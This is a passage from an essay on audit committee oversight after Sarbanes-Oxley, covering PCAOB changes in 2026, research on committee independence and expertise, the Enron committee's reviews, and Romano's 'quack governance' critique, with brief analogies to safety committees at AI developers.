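The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit public companies and brokers. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) describes the board as a response to collapses such as Enron's. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. Public companies pay most of the cost. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*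 (2026) reports that they are due to contribute $280.3 million in 2026, and brokers and dealers another $25.7 million.

An audit committee can therefore choose among firms that a regulator already inspects against published standards. A safety committee would have no comparable regulator inspecting the evaluators it hired. Its members would have to judge for themselves whether an evaluator was competent, which would be difficult for part-time directors.

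The PCAOB is not fully independent of the government of the day. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and any changes to its auditing standards (Thomson Reuters (2026), in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back*). On 30 January 2026 the SEC named a new chairman, the retired Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, keeping only George Botic from the previous board. The SEC's chairman had already pushed out the previous chair in July 2025, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, and another member had decided not to seek reappointment. Parker Poe therefore overstates what happened in January when it describes the removal of four of the five members. The new board was not complete until 10 August, when Kyle Hauptman took office (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB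 swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the SEC cut the chairman's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. In "A New Day at the PCAOB", the law firm Gunderson Dettmer expected the new members to loosen enforcement, simplify inspections and issue fewer new standards.

The record since then is mixed. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which fits the prediction (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units to strengthen misconduct investigations (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). A new standard on audit firms' own quality control is also due to take effect on 15 December (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions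 and answers resource on QC 1000*). It is too early to tell whether inspections and penalties will become weaker. If they do, audit committees will keep their legal powers but have less assurance about the auditors they hire.

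## Did independent audit committees reduce misreporting?

Companies with more independent and more financially expert audit committees tend to misreport less, but whether the 2002 mandate caused an improvement is much less certain. The evidence is better for financial expertise than for removing the last one or two insiders from a committee that is already mostly independent. The Act required fully independent committees, but it only required companies to disclose whether their committee had a financial expert.

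### How researchers measure misreporting

Researchers can't count false accounts directly, because a successful fraud looks like honest reporting. They count restatements, SEC enforcement cases or unusual accounting entries instead, and each of these measures misses some misreporting.

A company that restates its accounts is usually admitting that the earlier figures were wrong. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) examines 159 companies that announced restatements in 2000 or 2001, excluding restatements with technical causes such as a merger or a change of accounting method. In 130 cases the correction lowered profits. The companies' shares lost an average of 5.6 percent relative to the market in the three days around the announcement. However, some restatements correct honest mistakes, and a sample of restatements omits companies that misreport but never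 correct their accounts.

SEC enforcement cases usually involve more serious allegations, but there are few of them. The agency issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year between 2001 and 2014, compared with about 220 shareholder class actions. Agrawal and Chadha point out that an agency with limited staff is likely to pick prominent cases, which deter more people. A study based on these cases therefore partly measures whom the SEC chooses to pursue.

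Abnormal accruals can pick up manipulation that nobody has caught. An accrual is the part of profit that does not match cash coming in or going out, such as a sale on credit. Depreciation is a negative accrual, because it lowers profit without using any cash. A common method, the Jones model, estimates what accruals a company would normally have, given its growth and its equipment:

accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (plant and equipment) + abnormal accruals

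Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets to compare large companies with small ones. They fit a, b and c to all the companies in an industry in a given year and count whatever the formula doesn't predict as abnormal.

In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, Klein (2000) obtained average values of about 0.03 for b and −0.08 for c. Suppose Calder Pumps has $80 million of assets, including $50 million of plant and equipment, and its reported sales rose by $8 million to $100 million. With Klein's averages, its normal accruals would be about −$3.8 million, mostly because of depreciation. If the $4 million of early sales added $1 million to profit after the cost of making the pumps, its actual accruals might be −$2.8 million, leaving abnormal accruals of $1 million, or a little over 1 percent of assets. But the median company in Klein's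 sample had abnormal accruals of 4 percent of assets in one direction or the other, so Calder's accounts would look less manipulated than most.

The estimates can also be far off. No company in Klein's sample had total accruals larger than 41 percent of its assets, but the model estimated one company's abnormal accruals at 563 percent of its assets.

Misreporting leads to a restatement or enforcement case only if somebody discovers it. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, allows a rough estimate of how often nobody does. About a fifth of large listed companies used Andersen in 2001, and before the collapse its clients showed no more signs of misreporting than other companies. Afterwards, new auditors, journalists and short sellers had strong reasons to investigate them. Over the next two years, misreporting that had begun before the collapse came to light about three times as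 often at former Andersen clients as at other companies. If this scrutiny exposed all the misreporting at those clients, people normally detect about a third of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. If it missed some, the normal detection rate is lower.

A good audit committee may both prevent misreporting and expose it, so comparing numbers of restatements can hide its effect. Imagine 100 companies with strong committees, of which 10 misreport, and 100 with weak committees, of which 20 do. If 60 percent of the cases come to light in the strong group and 30 percent in the weak group, each group produces six restatements. A researcher comparing restatements would find no difference, even though the strong committees had halved misreporting. *Meta-analysis and the Accounting Literature* (Pomeroy and Thornton, 2008) also points out that an independent committee can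 make a company's accounts look worse by insisting on a restatement.

### Outside directors and fraud

Many early studies pair each company caught misreporting with a similar company that was not caught, then compare their boards.

Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies involved in fraud with 75 that were not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards, but having an audit committee made no significant difference. Outside directors with a business or family tie to the company were also more common where there was no fraud, so the result for outsiders did not depend on strict independence.

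Beasley's dissertation, *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud* (1994), had found, by contrast, that companies without fraud were significantly more likely to have an active audit committee. The difference may come from counting only active committees. National Telephone, for example, had an audit committee that never met. The dissertation also found that outside directors of companies without fraud owned more shares, had served longer and sat on fewer other boards. That suggests directors' time and motivation to do the job matter, as well as their independence from management.

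Other researchers disagreed about whether having an audit committee helps at all. Klein cites a study of 96 companies that faced SEC enforcement over manipulated earnings, which found that companies with a committee were less likely to face such enforcement. A smaller study of 41 companies that had to correct overstated profits had a similar result.

Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), in *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, studied frauds between 1978 and 2001 and found less fraud where boards and audit committees had more independent directors. They compared 133 accused companies with 133 others of similar size in the same industries, according to Accounting Today (2004) in *Study: Independent Directors Discourage Fraud*.

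### A majority, or every member?

Before the Act, many committees had an independent majority but also one or two members with ties to the company. The mandate changed membership mainly by removing those people, so comparing mostly independent committees with fully independent ones is more relevant than comparing good boards with terrible ones.

Klein compared abnormal accruals across 687 observations of large non-financial S&P 500 companies in the early 1990s. Independent directors were a majority on 87 percent of the audit committees and held every seat on 43 percent. After adjusting for company size, debt and several other factors, Klein found that abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies with majority-independent committees, but detected no effect from full independence.

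Full independence could still have a modest benefit or do modest harm. Klein's reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from accruals roughly 20 percent smaller to accruals roughly a third larger. The interval for majority independence is also wide, from about 5 to 50 percent smaller.

The majority result may be fragile too. In simpler tests without the adjustments, the association was no longer significant when Klein moved the cutoff for independent members from half to 40 or 60 percent. Klein interprets this as a sign that a majority is the critical threshold. But only about 90 of the 687 observations had a committee without an independent majority, so the result may depend on a few unusual companies.

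The published version, Klein (2002), makes a stronger case for independence. It reports that abnormal accruals rose sharply when committees became less independent. Tracking changes within a company is better than comparing different companies because many of the company's other features stay the same. But it does not establish which change caused the other, since independent directors may leave when they sense trouble.

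Agrawal and Chadha found no link between audit committee independence and restatements. They paired their 159 restating companies with 159 others of similar size in the same industries, and the audit committees in both groups were on average about 94 percent independent. Because the committees were nearly all alike in this respect, the comparison provides little evidence about the difference independence makes. The 2005 version of their article also reports no link.

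Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, examined 88 restatements that involved no allegation of fraud and did find that these were less common at companies with independent and active audit committees. Both studies used restatements, so their disagreement can't be explained by a difference in measures, such as accruals versus enforcement cases.

### Does an accountant on the committee help?

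The differences are larger for expertise. Agrawal and Chadha found that 33 percent of the comparison companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance on the audit committee, but only 15 percent of the companies that restated did. For the whole board, the figures were 44 and 18 percent. Abbott and colleagues also found fewer restatements where the committee had a financial expert.

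Agrawal and Chadha describe the effect of an expert on the audit committee as a 0.22 lower probability of restating. This figure applies to a pair of otherwise similar companies, one of which has restated. If only one of the two has an expert on its audit committee, the chance that it is the one that restated is about 28 percent instead of 50. An expert cannot cut an ordinary company's risk by 22 percentage points, because restatements are too rare.

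The study's definition of an expert is narrower than the SEC's. The study counted certified accountants, chartered financial analysts and people who had managed a company's finances, for example as treasurer. The SEC also accepts experience of supervising such people, which could let in a former chief executive who never prepared a set of accounts. The study therefore can't show that every director a company names as its financial expert is useful.

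It isn't clear which kind of financial expert helps most. In some data, expertise is most strongly associated with smaller abnormal accruals when committee members have worked in accounting. In data from after the Act, accountants did no better than other financial experts. Both kinds were associated with higher-quality accruals and fewer serious weaknesses in internal controls, but not with fewer restatements.

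Industry knowledge also seems to help. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found significantly less earnings management at companies whose audit committee included independent directors with experience in the same industry. At Calder, a director who had run a pump factory would know how long finished pumps normally stay in a warehouse, while an accountant might have to rely on what the finance chief said.

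Oddly, Agrawal and Chadha also found that the company's own finance chief sat on the audit committee at about 10 percent of the comparison companies but only 2 percent of those that restated. The difference stopped being significant once they accounted for other features of the board, so it is a poor argument for letting finance chiefs back onto audit committees. But it is consistent with committees of outsiders sometimes lacking information that an insider could have given them.

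Agrawal and Chadha's comparison gives little support to Congress's concern that consulting fees weakened audits. Non-audit work made up about half of what the typical company paid its auditor, whether or not the company later restated its earnings. But Agrawal and Chadha mention earlier research that linked such fees to earnings management, so the answer also depends partly on how misreporting is measured.

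### Combining the studies

Because so many results conflict, several researchers have used meta-analysis to combine the findings of earlier studies. Pomeroy and Thornton tried this for committee independence and concluded that they could not reliably calculate an overall effect. Researchers had defined financial reporting quality in too many ways, and the choice of measure explained about half of the variation in results across studies.

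Pomeroy and Thornton found that committees seemed to improve the audit more than the accounts themselves. For example, they were better at avoiding auditor resignations and going-concern reports than at avoiding restatements. A going-concern report is an auditor's warning that a company may fail, so avoiding one helps investors if the warning is needless but harms them if it is justified. Klein cites a study of 217 financially distressed manufacturers in which more warnings were a sign of a better committee, since auditors were less likely to give them when the committee had more insiders and directors with ties to the company.

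Reviews limited to one outcome, earnings management, have reached firmer conclusions. García-Meca and Sánchez-Ballesta (2009), in *Corporate Governance and Earnings Management*, combined 35 studies and attributed the conflicting results on committee independence to sampling error. The studies may all be measuring the same modest relationship, which by chance appears in only some samples. *Audit quality, corporate governance, and earnings management* (2010) covers 48 studies and finds less earnings management where committees are more independent. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management* covers 58 studies and finds the same for independence, size, expertise and the number of meetings.

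Audit committee independence may also be linked to less misconduct outside accounting. Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence* describes a review of research on corporate misconduct in general. The review compared the independence of the whole board, the audit committee and the board chair. Audit committee independence correlated most strongly with less misconduct.

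These reviews probably share many of the same studies, so they don't independently confirm one another. Pomeroy and Thornton also found evidence consistent with publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect. Combining published results can't correct for the unpublished ones. The disagreement also matters for policy. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) drew on twelve studies of committee independence and misstatements in criticizing the Act.

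### Did better committees cause better accounts?

A finance chief who moves sales from one year to the next has much more reason than an honest one to keep accountants off the audit committee. Honest companies could therefore end up with better committees even if the committees did nothing to reduce misreporting. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) describe a similar problem in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* Independent directors may make a company more open, but companies that are already open may also find it easier to use independent directors, and many earlier studies can't tell these explanations apart.

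The 2002 reforms offered a partial way around this. Some companies had to change their committees and others already complied, so researchers could compare what happened to each group. Suppose the restatement rate fell from 12 to 7 percent at the companies that had to change and from 9 to 7 percent at the others. Anything that affected all companies equally, such as a stronger economy, would account for two points of the fall in the first group. The remaining three points might be due to the new committees.

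*The Triangular Relationship Between Audit Committee Characteristics, Audit Input and Financial Reporting Quality* applies this method to actual restatements. Restatements fell more at companies that the reforms forced to change than at companies that had already complied. Audit fees and the use of industry-specialist auditors also rose more at the companies forced to change, but the decline in restatements was not related to these increases. This suggests that the committees themselves made a difference, and it is the most direct evidence that the mandate reduced misreporting.

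*Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015) discusses a weakness of this method in connection with the exchanges' rules on boards. The companies that had to change had chosen their old boards, probably for reasons related to the kind of companies they were. If they also had the poorest internal controls, the Act's control reports and executive certifications would have affected them more than other companies, and some of the extra decline would be due to those requirements rather than to committees. These companies may also have started with more restatements, which left more room for a decline.

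Even if the committees caused the whole effect, it would be hard to say which change produced it, because size, independence and expertise improved together. The new members were also not always as independent as the rules intended. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that some companies replaced insiders with outsiders who had social connections.

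### When outsiders know too little

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used the same forced changes to study company performance. Adding outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to get and worsened it when information was hard to get.

Their explanation is that outsiders are more likely to act in the shareholders' interest but know less than insiders. As information about a company gets harder to get, a board controlled by outsiders loses value faster than one controlled by insiders, until insiders are the better choice despite their self-interest. In this account, a chief executive who likes a friendly board will keep insiders in control even where outsiders would do better. A mandate helps shareholders at those companies, but hurts them where information is hard enough to get that insiders were the better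 choice.

Duchin and colleagues measured how hard it was to get information about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how inaccurate their profit forecasts were and how much they disagreed. Their 2007 draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, 36 percent of which did not meet the Act's requirements in 2000. On average, adding outsiders neither helped nor hurt. But where information was easy to get, a typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher and a market value relative to assets 11 percent higher. Where information was hard to get, the same increase went with a return on assets 2.2 points lower and a market value relative to assets 17.8 percent lower.

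These results are about profits and share prices, which provide little direct evidence about misreporting because a company can earn poor returns and still report them honestly. They also concern outsiders on the whole board, which sets strategy, while an audit committee has a narrower job and can question the auditor as well as management. But the underlying problem applies to any committee of outsiders, and it would probably be severe at an AI developer, where even specialists can struggle to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

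Armstrong and colleagues found that the difficulty of getting information about a company can change. They studied 1,849 companies around the time stock exchanges began to require boards with an independent majority. At companies that had to change, the independent share of the board rose by an average of 18 percentage points. To measure how much more insiders knew than other investors, the researchers used part of the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, which dealers widen to protect themselves against better-informed traders. That part shrank by about 6 percent. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies.

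The improvement was larger at companies that also had to make their audit committees more independent. Some of the improvement came before the boards changed, perhaps because managers had to share more information to attract new directors. But managers who seemed well protected from their boards, for instance because they owned a lot of shares, issued less precise forecasts after the reform, which suggests that managers can respond to a more independent board by telling it less.

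So a mandate may reduce the ignorance that makes outsiders ineffective. But the 6 percent figure is small, and it measures what investors could learn from public sources. Directors can also ask for internal budgets and reports, and interviews are a better way than market data to find out whether they get useful answers.

### Restatements before and after the Act

The share of large American companies whose accounts later needed restating for something worse than a clerical error rose from 7.2 percent in 1998–1999 to a peak of 18.3 percent in 2002–2003, just as the Act came in. Fraud seems to have peaked earlier. Judging by later class actions, the share of companies misleading investors was highest in 2000–2001, at 4.8 percent, and fell to 2.3 percent by 2004–2005.

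Neither the rise in restatements nor the rapid fall in fraud claims shows on its own whether the Act worked. Companies and auditors were looking much harder for errors after Enron, which would push restatements up even if the accounts were getting better. Fraud also tends to rise in booms and fall afterwards, so some of the decline after 2001 would probably have happened without any new law.

The later decline in restatements is just as hard to attribute to committees alone. The Act's executive certifications, auditor inspections and internal control audits also began within a few years. The committees themselves changed in ways that had little to do with membership. In *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Linck, Netter and Yang studied 8,000 public companies and found that directors' workload and risk increased. According to a 2007 draft of the study, audit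 committees met more than twice as often as before the Act, and the cost of insuring directors and officers more than doubled. Directors who meet more often and worry more about lawsuits may do a better job even without a stricter definition of independence.

Audit committees still varied in quality after the law required them to be formally independent. *Audit Committee Quality Indices, Firm value, Internal Control and Financial Reporting Quality* (Almaqoushi and Powell, 2017) scored committees on a range of characteristics from 2002 to 2012. Companies with higher scores had better financial reporting and internal controls. Independence could explain little of this difference, since nearly every listed company had to meet the same test. Better committees may not have caused it either, because companies that choose them may be better run in general.

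### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The grades below rate the evidence on reducing misreporting at listed companies. "Moderate" means that several studies found effects in the same direction but can't rule out other explanations.

| Feature | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Having an audit committee | Early studies disagree, and a committee that rarely meets may do nothing | Weak |
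| A majority of independent members | Klein found smaller abnormal accruals, and studies of fraud generally favor more independence | Moderate |
| Every member independent | Klein found no added benefit but could not rule out a modest one, and studies of restatements disagree | Weak |
| A financial expert | Large differences in restatements before the Act, but mixed results since | Moderate, and the best case for any single feature |
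| Industry experience | Wang and colleagues found less earnings management | Promising, but with little research so far |
| Frequent meetings | Active committees go with fewer restatements and less earnings management, but well-run companies may simply hold more meetings | Weak to moderate |
| The membership changes as a package | Restatements fell more at companies that had to change their committees | Moderate |
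| Power over the auditor, paid advisers and a complaints channel | None of these studies separates their effects from those of the other reforms | Unknown |

The last row covers most of what would have helped the warehouse supervisor and the auditor at Calder. The Act gave these powers to nearly every listed company's committee at about the same time, so researchers had no good comparison group. Committee membership is easier to study because it is public.

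## Do audit committees oversee in substance or only in form?

Most of the evidence suggests that some of what audit committees do is real checking and some is only a formality. They have become more active and knowledgeable since 2002. But auditors report that managers often still have the most influence over who audits the company, and that managers and auditors usually settle disputes before the committee hears about them.

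### Two explanations of what a committee does

*Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles* sets out researchers' two explanations of audit committees. In the monitoring explanation, the committee is a real check on managers who might misstate the accounts. In the ceremonial explanation, a company has a committee because investors and regulators expect a respectable company to have one, and the committee reassures them whether or not it checks anything. *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework* describes the committee meeting as a ceremonial performance that gives the company legitimacy.

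The two explanations predict different behavior in meetings. Suppose Calder's committee discusses the $600,000 sale of pumps that left the warehouse too late. If the directors are monitoring, one of them asks for the customer's letter, the finance chief can't be sure what they will ask next, and the sale may come out of the accounts. If the meeting is ceremonial, the finance chief shows slides, the auditor confirms that everything is in order, and the sale stays in the accounts. An outsider would see the same independent members and the same number of meetings either way. Statistical studies of committee membership therefore have trouble telling the two apart, and researchers have to examine meetings or talk to the people who attend them.

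### Enron's committee on paper

Few audit committees have had their meetings examined as closely as Enron's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed the company's records and interviewed 13 current and former directors for its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

Enron's audit committee was well qualified. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, had been an accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. Only one of the six members in 2001 seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. The committee's written charter required it to assess the quality of Enron's financial reporting and ensure that the auditor was independent.

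Two members' financial ties to Enron weakened the independence of its audit committee. Enron paid Wakeham $6,000 a month for consulting. Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a Texas cancer center where another member, John Mendelsohn, served as president. The 2002 Act would have made Wakeham, one of the two members with formal accounting training, choose between his consulting fees and his seat. It probably wouldn't have affected Mendelsohn, because the donations went to the cancer center, not to him.

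### What the committee heard and did

On 7 February 1999 Enron's audit committee met in London for about 90 minutes. Lay attended, as did four people from the auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Andersen team handed out a one-page list of Enron's main accounting issues with risk ratings of high, medium or low, and every issue had at least one "high". David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge, had written in his notes that many of Enron's practices "push limits". No director objected or asked for a second opinion, and Andersen did not recommend any change. Andersen gave the committee similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

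It is unclear how bluntly Duncan warned the committee. A lawyer for another Andersen partner said the committee heard the substance of the note, but Jaedicke did not remember being told that the practices pushed limits. By then Andersen had an obvious interest in saying it had warned the directors. Even so, the committee had received the page of risk ratings at the time of the warning, so its members knew the auditor considered several areas high-risk.

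Enron's audit committee also had to review the company's deals with LJM every year. LJM was a group of private investment funds run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, which put him on both sides of the deals. The full board had waived the company's code of conduct to allow this, and relied on the committee's reviews.

In February 2000 the committee received one sheet of paper that listed eight deals and described each in ten words or less. Members spent 15 to 30 minutes on it, or less than four minutes per deal. A year later they spent about the same time on 12 deals. They never asked for the internal approval forms, which were usually only a few pages long. Some forms lacked required signatures, and some deals had no form.

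Enron's directors replied that managers and accountants had misled them. One former director told Congress that more questions from the board would not have prevented the collapse (CNN Money, 2002). *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the product of the board's own inquiry, partly supports this defense. It found that the list of eight deals should have included ten. In 2001 nobody told the committee that two financial vehicles meant to protect Enron from investment losses owed the company about $175 million more than they could pay. But the report also criticized the directors for doing so little with the information they had. It put the annual reviews at only ten to fifteen minutes.

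The most troubling meeting was on 12 February 2001, when Duncan and a colleague met the audit committee. A week earlier, 14 senior Andersen partners had discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Powers and colleagues, the directors asked the managers to leave and invited the auditors to raise any concerns. A good audit committee is supposed to do this, but there is no evidence that the auditors mentioned LJM. Duncan reported that the audit had found no material weaknesses.

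Andersen had reasons to keep quiet. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. When a senator asked whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, Jaedicke said that such auditors "would not last very long". The directors had also done little to encourage candor. According to the Senate subcommittee, none of the committee members it interviewed had telephoned Andersen, and Jaedicke had rarely spoken to the firm outside meetings in more than ten years as chairman. A month after the private session, Andersen removed a senior partner from the Enron account at Enron's request. The directors said they never knew about the removal.

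Enron's audit committee meetings were scrutinized because the company collapsed. Committees at honest companies may have held equally brief reviews without anyone noticing, so the case can't show how common they were.

### What auditors and directors say

Interviews cover more companies, though in less detail. Gendron and Bedard (2006), for example, studied the people involved with audit committees rather than data about committee membership in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness*.

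The most useful comparison comes from auditors, because the same researchers interviewed them before and after the Act. In 2000, auditors often described committees as playing "a passive, ritualistic role", according to CFO. Auditors and committees met two or three times a year then, and more than six times on average by 2006. For the later study, *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. These auditors said that committees had become much more diligent, expert and powerful. They also said that they now relied more on a company's governance when planning an audit.

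The answers were less encouraging on two of the committee's main legal powers. Many auditors still saw management as having a major say in hiring and dismissing them, and about half said that talking to the committee did not help to resolve disputes with management. Wright attributes the influence over hiring to managers' daily work with the auditors, which leads directors to tend to trust the managers' judgment.

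Newer interviews give much the same picture. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes interviews with 21 partners at the largest firms, who averaged almost 27 years' experience. The partners found committees more capable than in earlier periods and spoke informally with committee chairs more often, which Enron's auditors rarely did. But they thought the chief executive or chief financial officer often had the most actual influence over the choice of auditor. They also said committees know little about cybersecurity and often rely on the auditors to teach them. A safety committee could similarly end up learning what an AI model can do from the people whose tests it is supposed to question.

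A British survey suggests that many discussions of financial reporting issues don't involve all three key parties: the finance chief, the auditor and the audit committee. *Boundary Spanning and Gatekeeping Roles of UK Audit Committees* covers 5,445 discussions, of which only 37 percent involved all three.

When a dispute never reaches the audit committee, it is unclear whether the committee's oversight worked. Suppose Calder's auditor threatens to take the $600,000 sale to the directors, and the finance chief immediately removes all $4 million of early sales from the accounts. The committee has worked well without meeting. But the auditor and the finance chief might instead agree to remove the $600,000 and leave the other $3.4 million unexamined. In both cases, the committee hears that they found a problem and fixed it. It would need to know what the auditor originally wanted to tell the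 two cases apart.

Directors view their own work more positively than auditors do. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, interviewed 22 experienced American directors, who said the Act had improved monitoring and gave much of the credit to its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. In Canada, by contrast, researchers at the Smith School of Business think reforms to audit committees have changed behavior less than reforms to audit firms have. They note that directors still commonly see their main role as supporting managers rather than monitoring them.

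*The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009) is the most detailed of these studies. Beasley and three colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies. Many members said they worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining committees that existed for show. Yet the researchers found both substantive and ceremonial behavior in all six areas of committee work they examined. Answers differed notably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined before and after the Act.

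Committee members have an obvious reason to describe themselves as diligent, so they are more persuasive when they admit that their work is ceremonial than when they say they work hard. Auditors also have their own interests, and all of these samples are too small to estimate what share of committees are mostly for show.

### Friends of the chief executive

Directors may hold back because they owe their seats to the chief executive they are supposed to oversee. Shivdasani and Yermack's *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* found that when the chief executive helped choose directors, either by sitting on the nominating committee or because no such committee existed, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Share prices also reacted less favorably when these companies appointed independent directors, apparently because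 investors doubted that directors chosen this way would be as independent as they appeared.

Studies of restatements disagree about independence, perhaps partly because they may count a chief executive's handpicked directors as independent. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) examines how the three are related. Keeping chief executives out of the formal nomination process may not be enough, because a powerful chief executive can still influence appointments through friends on the nominating committee.

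Friendship seems to matter more than acquaintance through work. A study by Bruynseels, described in CPA Practice Advisor (2014), distinguished chief executives' friends from people in their advisory networks. When committee members were friends of the chief executive, the external auditor was less likely to report serious weaknesses in internal controls, and more likely to report them late. The study suggests that such members are less critical of the chief executive's accounting policies and less willing to cause trouble when managers and auditors disagree. Better controls could also explain why auditors reported fewer weaknesses, but not why they reported them late.

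Kim found a similar pattern in executive pay. Chief executives with social ties to board members were paid more, and their pay depended less on company performance. None of this proves that friendship makes directors lenient, because a chief executive who wants lenient directors may look for them among friends. The distinction may not matter much to someone designing a committee, since the directors would be lenient either way.

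The federal independence test covers money and control, so a chief executive's close friend can pass it. A legal ban on friendship would be hard to write and even harder to enforce. Regulating who selects the committee's members is more practical, but it would not help much if the chief executive also controls the shareholders' votes.

### Signs that a committee is doing its job

A director's question can look like oversight even when it goes unanswered. In October 2000 Enron's directors decided to check how much Fastow was earning from LJM. They gave the job to Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the board's compensation committee. To avoid starting office gossip, he asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow. He asked twice, never received the information, and let the matter drop. A year later, after newspapers had reported on the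 deals, Fastow told him the total was $45 million.

LeMaistre asked the right question, but it would have been useful only if he had persisted. The evidence from Enron and from auditors suggests several other signs of whether a committee oversees in substance.

| Sign | What a working committee does | What happened at Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Questions change outcomes | Accounts, deals or audit plans sometimes change after a director objects | Nobody asked for a second opinion after Andersen's warnings |
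| Directors look behind summaries | Members ask for contracts, approval forms or test results | The committee never asked for the LJM approval forms |
| Requests don't disappear | An unanswered question returns at the next meeting | LeMaistre gave up after two attempts |
| The auditor speaks freely | The auditor raises problems in private, and the chair calls between meetings | A private session took place, but there is no evidence that Andersen raised LJM |
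| Directors control the agenda | The chair adds subjects that managers would rather avoid | Committee chairs usually worked out agendas with managers by telephone |
| The committee chooses the auditor | Directors compare firms and know why the audit team changes | Directors did not know that Enron had a partner removed |

Private sessions are the easiest of these to require by law, but also the easiest to reduce to a formality. It is much harder to fake a record of what directors asked for, what they received and what changed as a result. Investors rarely see such records. The Senate investigators got Enron's minutes only because they could issue subpoenas, and by then the company was bankrupt.

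## Was the board mandate in Sarbanes-Oxley a mistake?

If managers can fill an audit committee with friends and settle disputes before it meets, Congress may have been wrong to require one at every listed company. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, by the Yale law professor Romano (2005), is the best-known argument against the mandate. It attacked four of the Act's requirements: fully independent audit committees, limits on consulting by auditors, a ban on company loans to executives, and executive certification of the accounts.

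### Romano's argument

Romano reviewed 16 studies on audit committee independence. Ten found no benefit from making a committee fully independent, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though Romano considered three of those five too flawed to rely on. A few studies suggested that financial expertise mattered more, but the Act did not require it. Most of the 25 studies on consulting by auditors found no sign that the fees made audits worse.

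Romano attributes Congress's decision to act anyway to politics. In June 2002 only 20 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a lot of confidence in big business, the lowest share in more than a decade. Share prices were falling, and congressional elections were due in November. Business groups and accounting firms, which would normally have pointed out flaws in the bill, had lost much of their influence after Enron and Andersen collapsed.

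The Senate hearings did little to correct this. Two former chief accountants of the SEC wanted fully independent committees, and two governance experts told senators that such committees were already normal. A third former chief accountant submitted an article praising another author's argument that independent committees should not be expected to improve audits, but no senator pursued it. According to Romano, no witness showed awareness of the studies.

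Romano also objects that the proposals predated the crisis. Reformers had wanted independent committees and limits on consulting for years, and Enron's collapse let them present these ideas as the solution. The loan ban received even less scrutiny. The bill only required companies to disclose loans to executives until two senators had it amended on the Senate floor, without debate, to ban the loans.

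Other critics have made similar arguments. Larry Ribstein's "Bubble Laws" (2003), which Romano cites, argues that booms make fraud easier and that new regulation typically follows when prices collapse and the frauds come to light. Stephen Bainbridge applied the "quack" label to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. According to Davis (2015), Bainbridge argued that Dodd-Frank's governance mandates, including fully independent pay committees, had no basis in empirical research. The economist Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, also attributed the 2002 Act to the public's need for action in a crisis rather than to sound principles.

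### What Congress could have known

*Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (Spence and Prentice 2007) challenged Romano's reading of the studies. Romano's own list gives some grounds for criticism. Four of its 16 studies are about company performance, which the mandate was not meant to improve. The other 12 look less one-sided when sorted by the date of the version Romano cites.

| Studies in Romano's list | Benefit from full independence | No benefit, or inconsistent results |
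|---|---|---|
| Company performance | 0 | 4 |
| Quality of financial reporting, dated 2002 or earlier | 4 | 2 |
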